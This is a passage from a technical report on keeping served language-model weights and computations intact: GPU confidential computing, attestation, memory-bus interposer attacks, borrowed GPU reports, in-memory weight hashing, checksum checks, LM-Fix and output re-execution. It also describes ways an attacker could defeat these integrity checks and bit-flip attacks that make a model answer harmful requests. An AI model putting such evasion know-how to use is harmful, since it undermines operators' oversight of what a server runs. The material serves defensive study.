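Most of the protections described so far depend on an honest operator, because anyone who controls the host kernel and the GPU driver can turn them off. Confidential computing is meant to remove that dependence by running the model server in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's owner and operating system out of its memory. Remote users can check this environment through signed attestation reports. On recent GPUs, confidential computing slows a well-configured server by only a few per cent. But attestation doesn't detect changes to the weights after loading, and in 2025 researchers attached cheap equipment to the memory bus and stole keys used to sign the reports.

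### How a protected virtual machine gets a GPU

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer created in software. Several VMs can share one host under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change all their memory. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the CPU encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor and host kernel never receive, and blocks them from changing that memory.

The GPU is harder to include because it needs unencrypted data to compute with, and the CPU doesn't let devices read the VM's private memory. NVIDIA's answer is a confidential mode, which it introduced with Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and kept in Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's overview, but NVIDIA hasn't published the full design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed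 much of it on an H100 by recording how the driver communicates with the chip. The setup has four steps:

1. Secure boot. Small processors inside the GPU start one after another. Each piece of firmware runs only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature.
2. Key exchange. The driver inside the VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
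3. Blocking the host. A firewall on the GPU closes the protected part of its memory, and most of its control registers, to the rest of the machine.
4. Attestation. A verifier checks the GPU's signed report, and the user then marks the GPU as ready for work.

Data travels through a staging buffer, an area of host memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach. To load weights, software in the VM encrypts them and adds an authentication tag computed with a shared key. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks the tag, and decrypts the weights into its protected memory. Each channel also keeps a counter, so an old message fails the check if someone resends it.

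Gu and colleagues could only infer how weights travel, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later reported direct evidence from a B200. While 8.25 GiB of data left the GPU, calls to the decryption library handled 8.44 GiB.

The H100 study also found that some message headers and completion signals cross the staging buffer without protection. A malicious host could change the queue positions in those headers to repeat, reorder or drop commands to the GPU. It could also fake the signal that the GPU has finished erasing old data. The firewall leaves 1,042 register fields readable, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they do. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity, but they didn't show that anyone could use it to change a model's answers.

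### Which memory and links have which protection

Encryption alone doesn't guarantee integrity. AES, the usual cipher for memory, works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight BF16 weights. If an attacker flips one bit of an encrypted block, all eight weights decrypt to practically random values. About half of them will have the top exponent bit set, so some could be enormous. Without an authentication tag, the hardware doesn't detect the change. A Rowhammer flip in encrypted memory would do the same damage if ECC didn't correct it.

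An attacker can save an encrypted block and later put it back at the same address, where it decrypts to valid but outdated data. An authentication tag alone doesn't prevent this, because the old tag matches the old data. The hardware also has to track which version is the latest.

| Memory or link | Encrypted | Cryptographic integrity check | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VM's memory on the host | Yes | Depends on the processor; the common AES-XTS mode has none | The CPU blocks other software |
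| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Yes | Yes, apart from some headers and signals | None |
| HBM on Hopper | No | No | Firewall |
| HBM on B200 and B300 | Sources disagree | Not established | Firewall |
| GDDR7 on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Yes | Not stated | Firewall |
| NVLink on Hopper | No | No | One VM gets all the GPUs and switches |
| NVLink on B200 and B300 | Yes | Claimed, not independently tested | The host assigns GPUs to each VM |

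Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM, which matters because the HBM holds the model weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption as one of the B100's improvements over the H100, but its tests didn't include a B100. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, though they measured only speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) describe the memory as protected by a firewall but unencrypted. In their tests on a B300, matrix arithmetic in confidential mode ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. That result is consistent with unencrypted memory, but fast encryption hardware could also produce it, and their account of the design comes from the H100 study.

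In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) mentions encrypted traffic to the memory chips for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card with GDDR7, but not for the B200. Customers should therefore assume that the B200's HBM is access-controlled but not encrypted. Leaving HBM unencrypted is less risky than leaving GDDR7 unencrypted, because HBM sits inside the GPU package, where an attacker can't easily attach a probe, while GDDR7 chips are separate parts on the circuit board.

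NVLink is the fast connection between GPUs. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed and assigned all eight GPUs and their four switches to one VM. The B200 and B300 encrypt this traffic in hardware, so VMs can safely share the switches as long as that encryption holds.

Confidential mode also removes some of the risk from co-tenants. In NVIDIA's August 2025 software, each GPU is assigned to one protected VM and the Multi-Process Service isn't available, so another customer can't run kernels on the same GPU as the model. Programs inside the VM can still interfere with each other.

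### One attestation, step by step

A customer who wants to check a server before sending it a prompt needs two reports from the server, one from the CPU and one from the GPU.

The CPU's report covers the VM. At startup, the CPU hashes the VM's initial contents, such as the firmware, and later signs a report containing the result. The measured firmware can then check or record the operating system and programs that load after it. The customer verifies the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with Intel or AMD, and compares the hashes with those of a software version they trust.

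The GPU's report rests on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a separate attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues describe the rest of the check on an H100:

1. The verifier collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one, the root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
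2. It checks each signature and asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and firmware. The records hold hashes of components such as firmware and configuration.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct values for those versions and compares every measurement with them. A single mismatch fails the check.

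The verifier can run inside the protected VM. In that case, the customer relies on the CPU's report to show that the verifier is genuine.

Customers shouldn't skip attestation, because a GPU might be in developer mode. The driver normally refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but in developer mode the GPU is marked as ready at startup. According to NVIDIA, attestation identifies a GPU in this mode and fails.

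### Adding a digest of the weights

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, so they are the same whichever model the server loads. The VM can add the missing information by hashing the weight files and including the resulting digest in the CPU's report. TDX has registers for measurements taken after launch, which software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the digest)

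TDX and SEV-SNP reports also have a 64-byte field that the VM can fill. It could hold a hash of the weights digest, a random number from the customer, and the public key for the customer's connection. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key shows that the connection ends inside this VM. The server sends the three values with the report so that the customer can recompute the hash.

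Alternatively, the operator can write the expected digest into the VM's software and have the loader reject weights that don't match it. The launch measurement then also covers the choice of model. In each case, the customer compares the digest with one the model's developer has published. A developer could publish the digest of a secret model without revealing its weights.

Hashing the 63 GB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, would take about 32 seconds on one core at 2 GB per second, or about two seconds if 16 cores each hashed a part. The digest is computed from the weight file, and the weights may be split or quantized before they reach the GPU, so the customer has to trust the measured loading code to convert them correctly.

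### What a valid report leaves open

If a bit flips in a weight after loading, the next attestation report will still contain the same measurements and a valid signature. NVIDIA advises customers to repeat attestation regularly, which can reveal a GPU restarted with different firmware or settings. However, repeating attestation does not reread the weights, so detecting the flip would require repeated checks of the weights themselves.

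A measured serving engine can also contain a memory bug. If a customer of a protected vLLM server sent the malformed video described earlier, the faulty decoder would write past its buffer just as it would on an unprotected server. The attacker's code would then run inside the VM, with access to the unencrypted weights and prompts. The attestation report identifies the software version, so other customers could refuse to use that version once the flaw became public. The operator would find the attack harder to investigate, because confidential mode also prevents the operator from reading the VM's memory.

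The hardware firewall controls outside access to protected memory. It does not prevent out-of-bounds writes by a faulty GPU kernel, because the kernel runs inside the firewall and is authorised to write to that memory.

On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, software on the host programs the switches that carry NVLink traffic. Yin and Wang found that a customer could use attestation to check the GPUs and the health of their links, but not the identity of that software or the routes it had set. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the customer has to trust the host to configure the switches properly.

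### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All three target the CPU's side of confidential computing. The table includes SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM.

| Attack | Host memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
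|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Stole an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory, and faked SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stole keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys |

Battering RAM attacks memory integrity directly. Its interposer passes the boot checks because it behaves normally during startup. Later it redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, which allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, traces both Battering RAM and WireTap to memory encryption that lacks integrity and freshness checks.

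WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They exploit the CPU's deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block. If a location can hold only 16 values, an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise all of them from then on. WireTap used a dictionary of such encrypted values to recover an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media.

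A stolen attestation key turns a breach of confidentiality into an integrity problem. The attacker can sign a report describing a protected VM with the right model, then run a different model or edit the answers on an ordinary machine. Because the key also works away from the server it came from, a customer of a well-guarded data centre could receive a false report signed with a key stolen from someone else's server, at least until Intel revoked it. Providers could reduce this risk by registering their own CPUs, so that customers can reject reports from any others.

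The attacks require physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team considers brief access enough, and names rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers. Someone could also fit the interposer during manufacturing or shipping. TEE.fail also requires control of the host kernel, according to a press report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a dishonest operator already has that control.

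### Borrowed GPU reports

The TEE.fail team also got past GPU attestation without stealing a GPU's key or forging its signature. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPUs don't tie a report to a particular VM. An attacker can therefore request a genuine report from their own GPU and present it with a false CPU report. The customer sees two valid signatures, but the model runs without protection on different hardware.

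Tying the two reports together would stop this simple borrowing, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with a stolen CPU key. That attacker could connect a real confidential GPU to an unprotected VM and sign a false report that the VM is protected. The GPU's report would be accurate, but the attacker would hold the VM's copy of the encryption keys and could change the weights before the GPU received them.

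### The vendors' reply

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix because SEV-SNP isn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel maintained its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. In its reply to WireTap, Intel acknowledged that its AES-XTS memory encryption gives no integrity or replay protection against a physical attacker (reproduced in Spanish in Masterhacks' *El nuevo ataque WireTap extrae la clave ECDSA de Intel SGX*).

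These replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but they undercut a main selling point of confidential computing, which is protection from the machine's owner. The owner has the easiest physical access to the machine. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential mode does include attackers with physical access to the host, and excludes only advanced methods such as opening the chip's package. But the GPU receives its weights and commands from the protected VM, so the combined system can't be safer than the CPU side.

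Confidential computing still protects against a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor or against an administrator who never enters the data centre. Customers who want protection from the provider itself need some other reason to trust its physical security.

The WireTap paper suggests replacing deterministic encryption, among other measures. Current processors have the encryption built in, so a full fix would probably require new hardware.

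### What confidential inference costs

Two 2026 studies measured language models on Blackwell servers with Intel TDX. Both teams have a stake in the technology, since Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang work at Phala, a network that relies on confidential computing. Their results are still useful because both teams compared the same kind of server with confidential mode on and off.

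| Workload | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard SGLang without CUDA graphs | B200 | 35% to 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B at a fixed, low request rate | B300 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, default vLLM settings | B300 | 13% to 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B, default vLLM settings | B300 | 28% |

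At full load, serving the same traffic takes about 3% more GPUs after a 3% loss and about 35% more after a 26% loss. NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal inference performance, which fits the tuned results but not the results with default settings.

Almost all of the loss comes from outside the GPU's own computation. On the B200, each command to start a GPU kernel took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of text generation, with 181 such commands. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The slower commands account for about 2.2 of the 3.8 added milliseconds, so other delays must contribute. A CUDA graph, which packs the whole step into one command, cut the slowdown to 4%.

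CUDA graphs don't eliminate the slowdown. Yin and Wang had them enabled when Qwen3.6-27B lost 26% of its performance. They traced that loss to small copies between the VM and the GPU, which run one at a time in confidential mode instead of in parallel. By default, vLLM tries to overlap these copies with other work, which increased the loss. In one test, turning the overlap off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on a server without confidential mode.

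The paper puts the remaining overhead of confidential mode at about 1% because it compares two servers that both have overlap turned off. An operator not using confidential mode would leave overlap on, so the practical loss in this test is about 9%. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs during a limited period of access, so small differences between them mean little.

Confidential mode also affects how long a model takes to load. With vLLM's default loader, GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a B300 in confidential mode. A loader designed for that mode took 8.4 seconds after some preparation. Load time matters for integrity because reloading the weights is the simplest way to repair a corrupted model, and operators will do it more readily if it takes seconds.

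Newer hardware should reduce this overhead by letting the GPU read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted link, without a staging buffer. Linux 6.19 added initial support in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Vera Rubin NVL72 will protect 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single system. Direct access would also require more trust in the GPU, because a compromised GPU could then bypass the driver's checks and change the VM's private memory.

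## Checking weights and computations while the model runs

Attestation shows what a server started with. To check that the weights are still correct later, the server has to read them again or test the results computed from them. Both kinds of check run in software on existing GPUs, and some slow the server by only a few per cent or less. GPUs sometimes produce wrong results by accident, so operators have a reason to run these checks even if they aren't worried about attackers.

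### Signed model files

A digital signature lets users check who published a model and whether anyone has changed its files since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher lists every file with its cryptographic hash and signs the list, which can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. A user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

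Google (2025) launched the first stable version of a library for signing models with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, a security company. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Publishers can use their own keys or the Sigstore service, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service also records each signature in a log, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name.

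The signature has to cover the model's computational graph, which describes the operations and the order they run in, as well as the weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes an attack that changes the graph without changing the weights.

*BadEngram* (2026) includes a verifier that rejects missing, extra or altered files. In a test on a full production model, the verifier identified the six tensors that an attack had changed. But it can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, or a change made after verification. If a server verifies its files at 9:00 and a weight flips in GPU memory at 9:05, verifying the files again at 10:00 will still succeed.

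### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

The server can compute a reference digest of the weights just after loading them into GPU memory. It can then detect later changes by hashing the weights there at regular intervals and comparing each result with the reference.

A model with 70 billion parameters in BF16 has 140 GB of weights. Split over four GPUs, that is 35 GB each. If a GPU reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, one pass takes

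35 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 10 milliseconds

Running the check every 10 seconds would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time, but a changed weight could affect answers for up to 10 seconds before the check detected it. Checking every second would cut this to one second and use about 1% of the GPU's time.

This estimate assumes that the GPU reads at full speed and that the hash calculation keeps up. A cryptographic hash needs many operations per byte, so hashing may be slower. At a tenth of the speed, a pass would take 100 milliseconds, and the 10-second schedule would take up 1% of the GPU's time. Requests would also have to wait during each pass, unless the serving engine split the pass into small pieces and ran them between other work.

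*Sentry* (2025) shows how to hash a model on the GPU with a Merkle tree. Many threads hash separate blocks in parallel, and the program combines the results, level by level, into a single digest. The simpler version first copies all the layers into one contiguous block, which doubles the memory needed. In the example above, that would take 70 GB per GPU and leave little room for the KV cache on an 80 GB card. Hashing each layer in place avoids the copy.

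Keeping the block hashes as well as the final digest would make repairs easier, because a mismatch would show which block to reload. With 1 MB blocks, each GPU's weights would need 35,000 32-byte hashes, or about 1.1 MB in total.

### Protecting the check itself

The reference digest has to be computed from the weights after splitting and quantizing. The loading program can do this as soon as it has verified the signed files and loaded the weights. It shouldn't keep the digest in GPU memory, where an attacker who can rewrite the weights could rewrite the digest too. Host memory that the GPU can't reach is safer. A separate machine is safer still, since GPUBreach showed that an attacker can go from the GPU to root access on the host.

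An attacker who can corrupt page tables can defeat the check even if the digest is safe. The attacker makes an altered copy of one page of weights and leaves the original intact. If the checker is a separate process with its own page table, the attacker can direct the model to the altered copy and the checker to the original. If both run in the same process, they read the same page, so the attacker would have to switch the mapping back before every check.

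Checking at random times makes that kind of switching risky. If checks run every 10 seconds on average, a change that lasts one second has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of being caught. An attacker who kept repeating it would soon trigger an alarm.

An attacker could also alter the checker so that it always reports a match. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes combining GPU hashing with Intel TDX, which would protect the verification program from the host's administrator. But the GPU kernel that reads the weights would still be in GPU memory, where an attacker with control of the page tables could change it.

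If the server sends each hash to another machine for checking, that machine can supply a new random number to include in the hash, so a compromised server can't resend an old answer. But the server could still keep a clean copy of the weights in host memory and hash that instead. Periodic hashing is therefore a strong check against Rowhammer flips and stray writes in the weights, but a weak one against someone who controls the whole machine.

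The same pass can check the GPU code, which also stays constant after loading. This would catch the change to cuBLAS that ruined the image classifiers, provided the checker was intact. The pass can't check the KV cache this way, because the model adds to the cache at every step.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weight matrices. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, a method dating from 1984, can check each multiplication with a checksum as it happens.

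Take the input X = [1, 2] and the weights W = [[1, 0], [3, 4]]. When the server loads W, it adds up each row and stores the sums, 1 and 7. It can then calculate the total of the output in two ways:

- The multiplication gives XW = [7, 8], which adds up to 15.
- The input times the stored sums gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 15.

Now suppose the weights are in INT8 and the top bit of the 3 flips, turning it into −125. The output becomes [−249, 8], which adds up to −241. The stored sums still give 15, so the server detects an error before it uses the result.

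The check needs little arithmetic. For each token, a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix takes about 26 million multiplications, and the check adds 5,120 more multiplications and about 10,000 additions. Extra memory access adds more overhead than the arithmetic because, according to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory. Adding the check to every GPU kernel also takes a lot of programming. The study therefore protects only selected operations, and reports that this recovers most of the accuracy lost to faults with a fraction of the overhead of full protection.

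Computing the sums at loading matters for memory integrity. The method in *Not All Errors Are Equal* instead adds up the inputs and multiplies the total by the current weights. This can detect a faulty multiplication but not a weight that flipped beforehand, because both sides of the comparison then use the wrong value and still agree.

Stored sums can miss changes that cancel out. If the second row of W changes from [3, 4] to [2, 5], its sum is still 7. The output becomes [5, 10] instead of [7, 8], but its total is still 15. Accidental changes will rarely cancel out, but an attacker who knew about the check could search for pairs of changes that do. A second sum, with each column multiplied by a different secret number, would catch most of these pairs. With multipliers of 1 and 2, for example, the second row's sum would change from 11 to 12.

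### How much rounding to allow

Real models round their results, so the two totals seldom match exactly. For example, BF16 can store only even numbers between 256 and 512. The check needs a tolerance wide enough to avoid constant false alarms but narrow enough to catch real errors.

The usual formula for this tolerance works only if the length of the calculation times the relative spacing of the numbers is at most 0.01. For 4,096 numbers in BF16, it is

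4,096 × 2^−7 = 32

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set the tolerance by measurement instead. He ran about 20,000 correct multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a Tesla T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, and recorded the differences caused by rounding. From these he estimated a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results:

| Bits flipped | Caught |
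|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| The sign bit | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| One of the top four fraction bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| One, two or four of the lowest fraction bits | 0 of 600 |

The target, set before the experiment, was to catch 90% of exponent flips. These results don't directly measure how well the method detects changed weights, because Khosla flipped bits only in the output. A changed weight affects every token that uses it, which gives the check more chances to detect the error.

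Even one false alarm per million multiplications is a lot for a busy server. Each of Khosla's multiplications had 4,096 rows, so the rate is about one false alarm per 4.1 billion rows. A model with 224 weight matrices that serves 64 requests at once and runs 50 steps a second would process 716,800 rows a second. If the rate per row stayed the same, it would raise a false alarm about every 95 minutes.

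The check should also raise an alarm for any value that is infinite or NaN. Khosla's analysis code at first missed some of the largest errors because comparing these values with the threshold returned "false".

ByteDance reduced the rounding problem in AEGIS, a system for model training described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA's matrix hardware and similar designs add up BF16 products in the more precise FP32 format, then round the result. AEGIS computes its checksum before that rounding. When the team injected errors as large as the typical FP32 checksum difference, the FP32 checksum caught 98% of them and the BF16 checksum caught none. The BF16 checksum reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large.

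*V-ABFT* (2026) instead adjusts the tolerance according to the variance of the data. On Ascend AI processors, it slowed matrix multiplication by 11.98% on average.

AEGIS filters out remaining false alarms by saving a small part of any suspicious calculation and repeating it when the GPU is idle. It reports an error only if the two results differ. This works for occasional arithmetic errors, but the repeat uses the weights already in memory. If a bit in one of those weights has flipped, the repeat will normally give the same wrong result and AEGIS will dismiss the alarm. To catch these errors, a model server would have to repeat the calculation with a clean copy of the weights.

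### Testing the whole model with a known input

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tests the model end to end by sending it a fixed input and recording the values in its final layer, just before the model picks a token. It repeats the test after each user request and compares the new values with the stored ones. Any difference counts as an error, even if the model would still pick the same token.

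The team flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A longer test input catches more flips but takes more time, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 show:

| Test length in tokens | Single flips caught | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 17.0% |

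With 200 tokens, LM-Fix caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of single bit flips, depending on the model, and slowed responses by 1% to 7.7%. The abstract's figure is more than 94%, but five of the ten models fell short of that. When several bits flipped at once, the detection rate was close to 100%.

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight and did not meaningfully change perplexity. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them "safe", which is reasonable for accidental flips. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss a change that affects the answer to only one question.

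LM-Fix also caught every attempt in tests of two published attacks that make a model answer harmful requests, each with 5 to 25 bit flips. Those tests used only one model, Llama-3.2-3B in FP8, and the attackers didn't know about LM-Fix. An attacker who knew the test input could limit the bit search to flips that left the recorded values unchanged. Many flips would meet that condition if the test input were short. Keeping the input secret would help, and so would choosing it at random from a large set.

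The exact comparison is hard to use on a busy server because the values can change slightly when the engine groups requests differently. The test has to run under fixed conditions or it will raise false alarms. LM-Fix runs its test before the user receives the answer, but most chat services send each word as soon as it is ready. In a mixture-of-experts model, the test would miss changes in any expert that the test tokens don't use.

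After an alarm, LM-Fix finds the damaged layer, then the rows and columns that contain the wrong weights. It recovers the original values by solving equations based on stored data. In the earlier matrix example, if the stored sum of a row is 7 and the undamaged weight is 4, the damaged weight must have been 3. LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The stored data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, or about 3 to 7 GB for 140 GB of weights.

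### Newer defences and informed attackers

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a defence for models that control robots against attackers who knew about the defence. The study assumed that some weights were fully protected, then repeated the full search for damaging flips on the rest. Protecting 3.1% to 5.3% of the weights increased the number of flips needed in one type of model, though the attacker could still look for targets elsewhere. By comparison, one parity byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 GB to a 7-billion-parameter INT8 model.

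The same study shows why random flips are a poor substitute for an attack in such tests. An unmodified robot put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 16 of 20 with weight changes equivalent to 100 random flips, but failed every time with 100 chosen flips.

*SILK* (2026) embeds check data in low-bit weights and authenticates the weights as they stream in for each calculation. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) aims to make a model withstand bit flips without retraining it. This would limit the damage, but the operator would still need a separate check to detect the flips.

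### When GPUs make mistakes on their own

ByteDance ran AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 cases of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one case per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a fleet of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 cases caused a visible failure. The rate may be different in serving, and AEGIS will have missed some errors.

According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), silent data corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and Google reported that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

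*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of them. Some GPUs failed only on certain operations or ranges of numbers. When the team repeated the work that had exposed the fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Testing GPUs only before they enter service isn't enough either, because about 40% of the faults appeared around a year later.

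ECC error counts gave no warning, which makes sense because most of these faults were in the GPU's processing circuits. Zheng and colleagues say memory wasn't the source in their cases. But Lei and colleagues, who also worked with ByteDance's GPUs, traced one incident to a single flipped bit in HBM that ECC hadn't reported.

These accidents give operators a reason to run checks even if they don't expect an attack, and they mean that most real alarms will probably have accidental causes. Comparing the results of different checks can help narrow down the cause. If the hash of the weights has changed, something altered the memory. If the hash still matches but a multiplication is wrong, a faulty processor or altered GPU code is more likely. Software bugs can also cause alarms. AEGIS detected one where a GPU kernel in ByteDance's training software wrote outside its buffer.

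ByteDance's results only partly apply to model servers. AEGIS found 12 of the 18 cases by comparing calculations that training already performs twice to save memory. A model server normally performs each calculation once, so repeating it for comparison would require extra computation. Rerunning only a small sample of requests on a second GPU would require less, but could take a long time to detect a rare fault.

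### Recovering after an alarm

When a check fails, the operator should stop sending requests to the affected copy of the model and save the evidence, including the damaged block of weights and the GPU's error logs. Repairing the weights immediately, as LM-Fix does, restores service fastest but can destroy clues about the cause.

Reloading the weights fixes the changed values if the source is clean. The server should verify the signed files again and read them from disk, because the operating system's page cache could hold a corrupted copy. It should also discard the KV cache, because vectors computed with the wrong weights would keep affecting conversations after the repair, and a shared prefix could carry the error into new ones.

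Reloading the weights isn't enough if the page tables, GPU code or host may also have changed. Restarting the server process loads fresh GPU code, and resetting the GPU clears its memory. If an attacker may have gained root access, the operator has to reinstall the machine or move the service to another one.

The operator should keep the suspect card out of service until tests identify the cause. A restart can hide a hardware fault. Lei and colleagues found that a GPU with a known memory problem passed every test after a reboot, then corrupted data again a month later. NVIDIA's error logs and standard tests are a useful start, but in ByteDance's comparison the manufacturer's tests found only two of eight faulty machines.

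Repeating the exact work that triggered the alarm is more reliable. Zheng and colleagues run the same calculation on the suspect GPU and a healthy one, using settings that make working hardware produce bit-for-bit identical results. Their system has dealt with 40 incidents. Training resumes on healthy machines within an hour, and the team confirms the faulty GPU separately. To do the same, a model server would have to save its random settings, the way it grouped requests, and the requests themselves, which means storing users' prompts at least briefly.

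The operator also has to decide which past answers to distrust. If a hash of the weights passed at 12:00:00 and failed at 12:00:10, every answer the model worked on between those checks is suspect. At 20 new requests a second, that is about 200 requests, plus those already in progress. The server must record which copy of the model handled each request so the operator can rerun the affected requests and notify customers who may have acted on a wrong answer.

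An intermittent arithmetic fault leaves no such clear starting point, because the weights are correct the whole time. The GPU may have produced occasional wrong answers for months before one triggered an alarm. Rerunning a sample of its earlier work on healthy hardware can roughly show how often it failed, but a clean sample doesn't prove that the other answers were right.

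## Checking a provider's outputs from outside

A customer can't hash the weights in a provider's GPU, and an attestation report only shows what the server started with. But the customer has the prompt and the answer, and anyone with a trusted copy of the model can run the same prompt and compare the results. This is called re-execution. Researchers have developed several versions of it, mainly to catch providers who secretly serve a smaller or compressed model.

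Honest providers make mistakes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug prevented the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts.

### Why honest runs differ

Re-execution is difficult because the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, for example, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

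The order of additions depends partly on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that GPU kernels split long sums differently for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore change because other customers are using the service at the same time. Willison (2025) quotes a study by the AI company Thinking Machines that identifies this as the main reason outputs vary. In one experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always chose the most likely token.

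Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines used them to run Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, and SGLang has a similar mode. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, but this is a vendor's figure. The auditor also needs the same GPU type and software as the provider, because a difference in either can change the order of the additions.

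Most services also choose tokens partly at random. A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the provider and the auditor can get the same numbers by using the same seed. Rounding can still change a close choice between two tokens.

The auditor can check an answer by feeding the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the model in one pass, which gives the model's prediction at every position. This is faster than regenerating the answer because the GPU processes all the tokens in parallel. It also stops one early difference from affecting the rest of the comparison, since the auditor's model predicts each token from the provider's own preceding text.

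### Fingerprints of internal values

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare values from inside the model, called activations, as well as the text:

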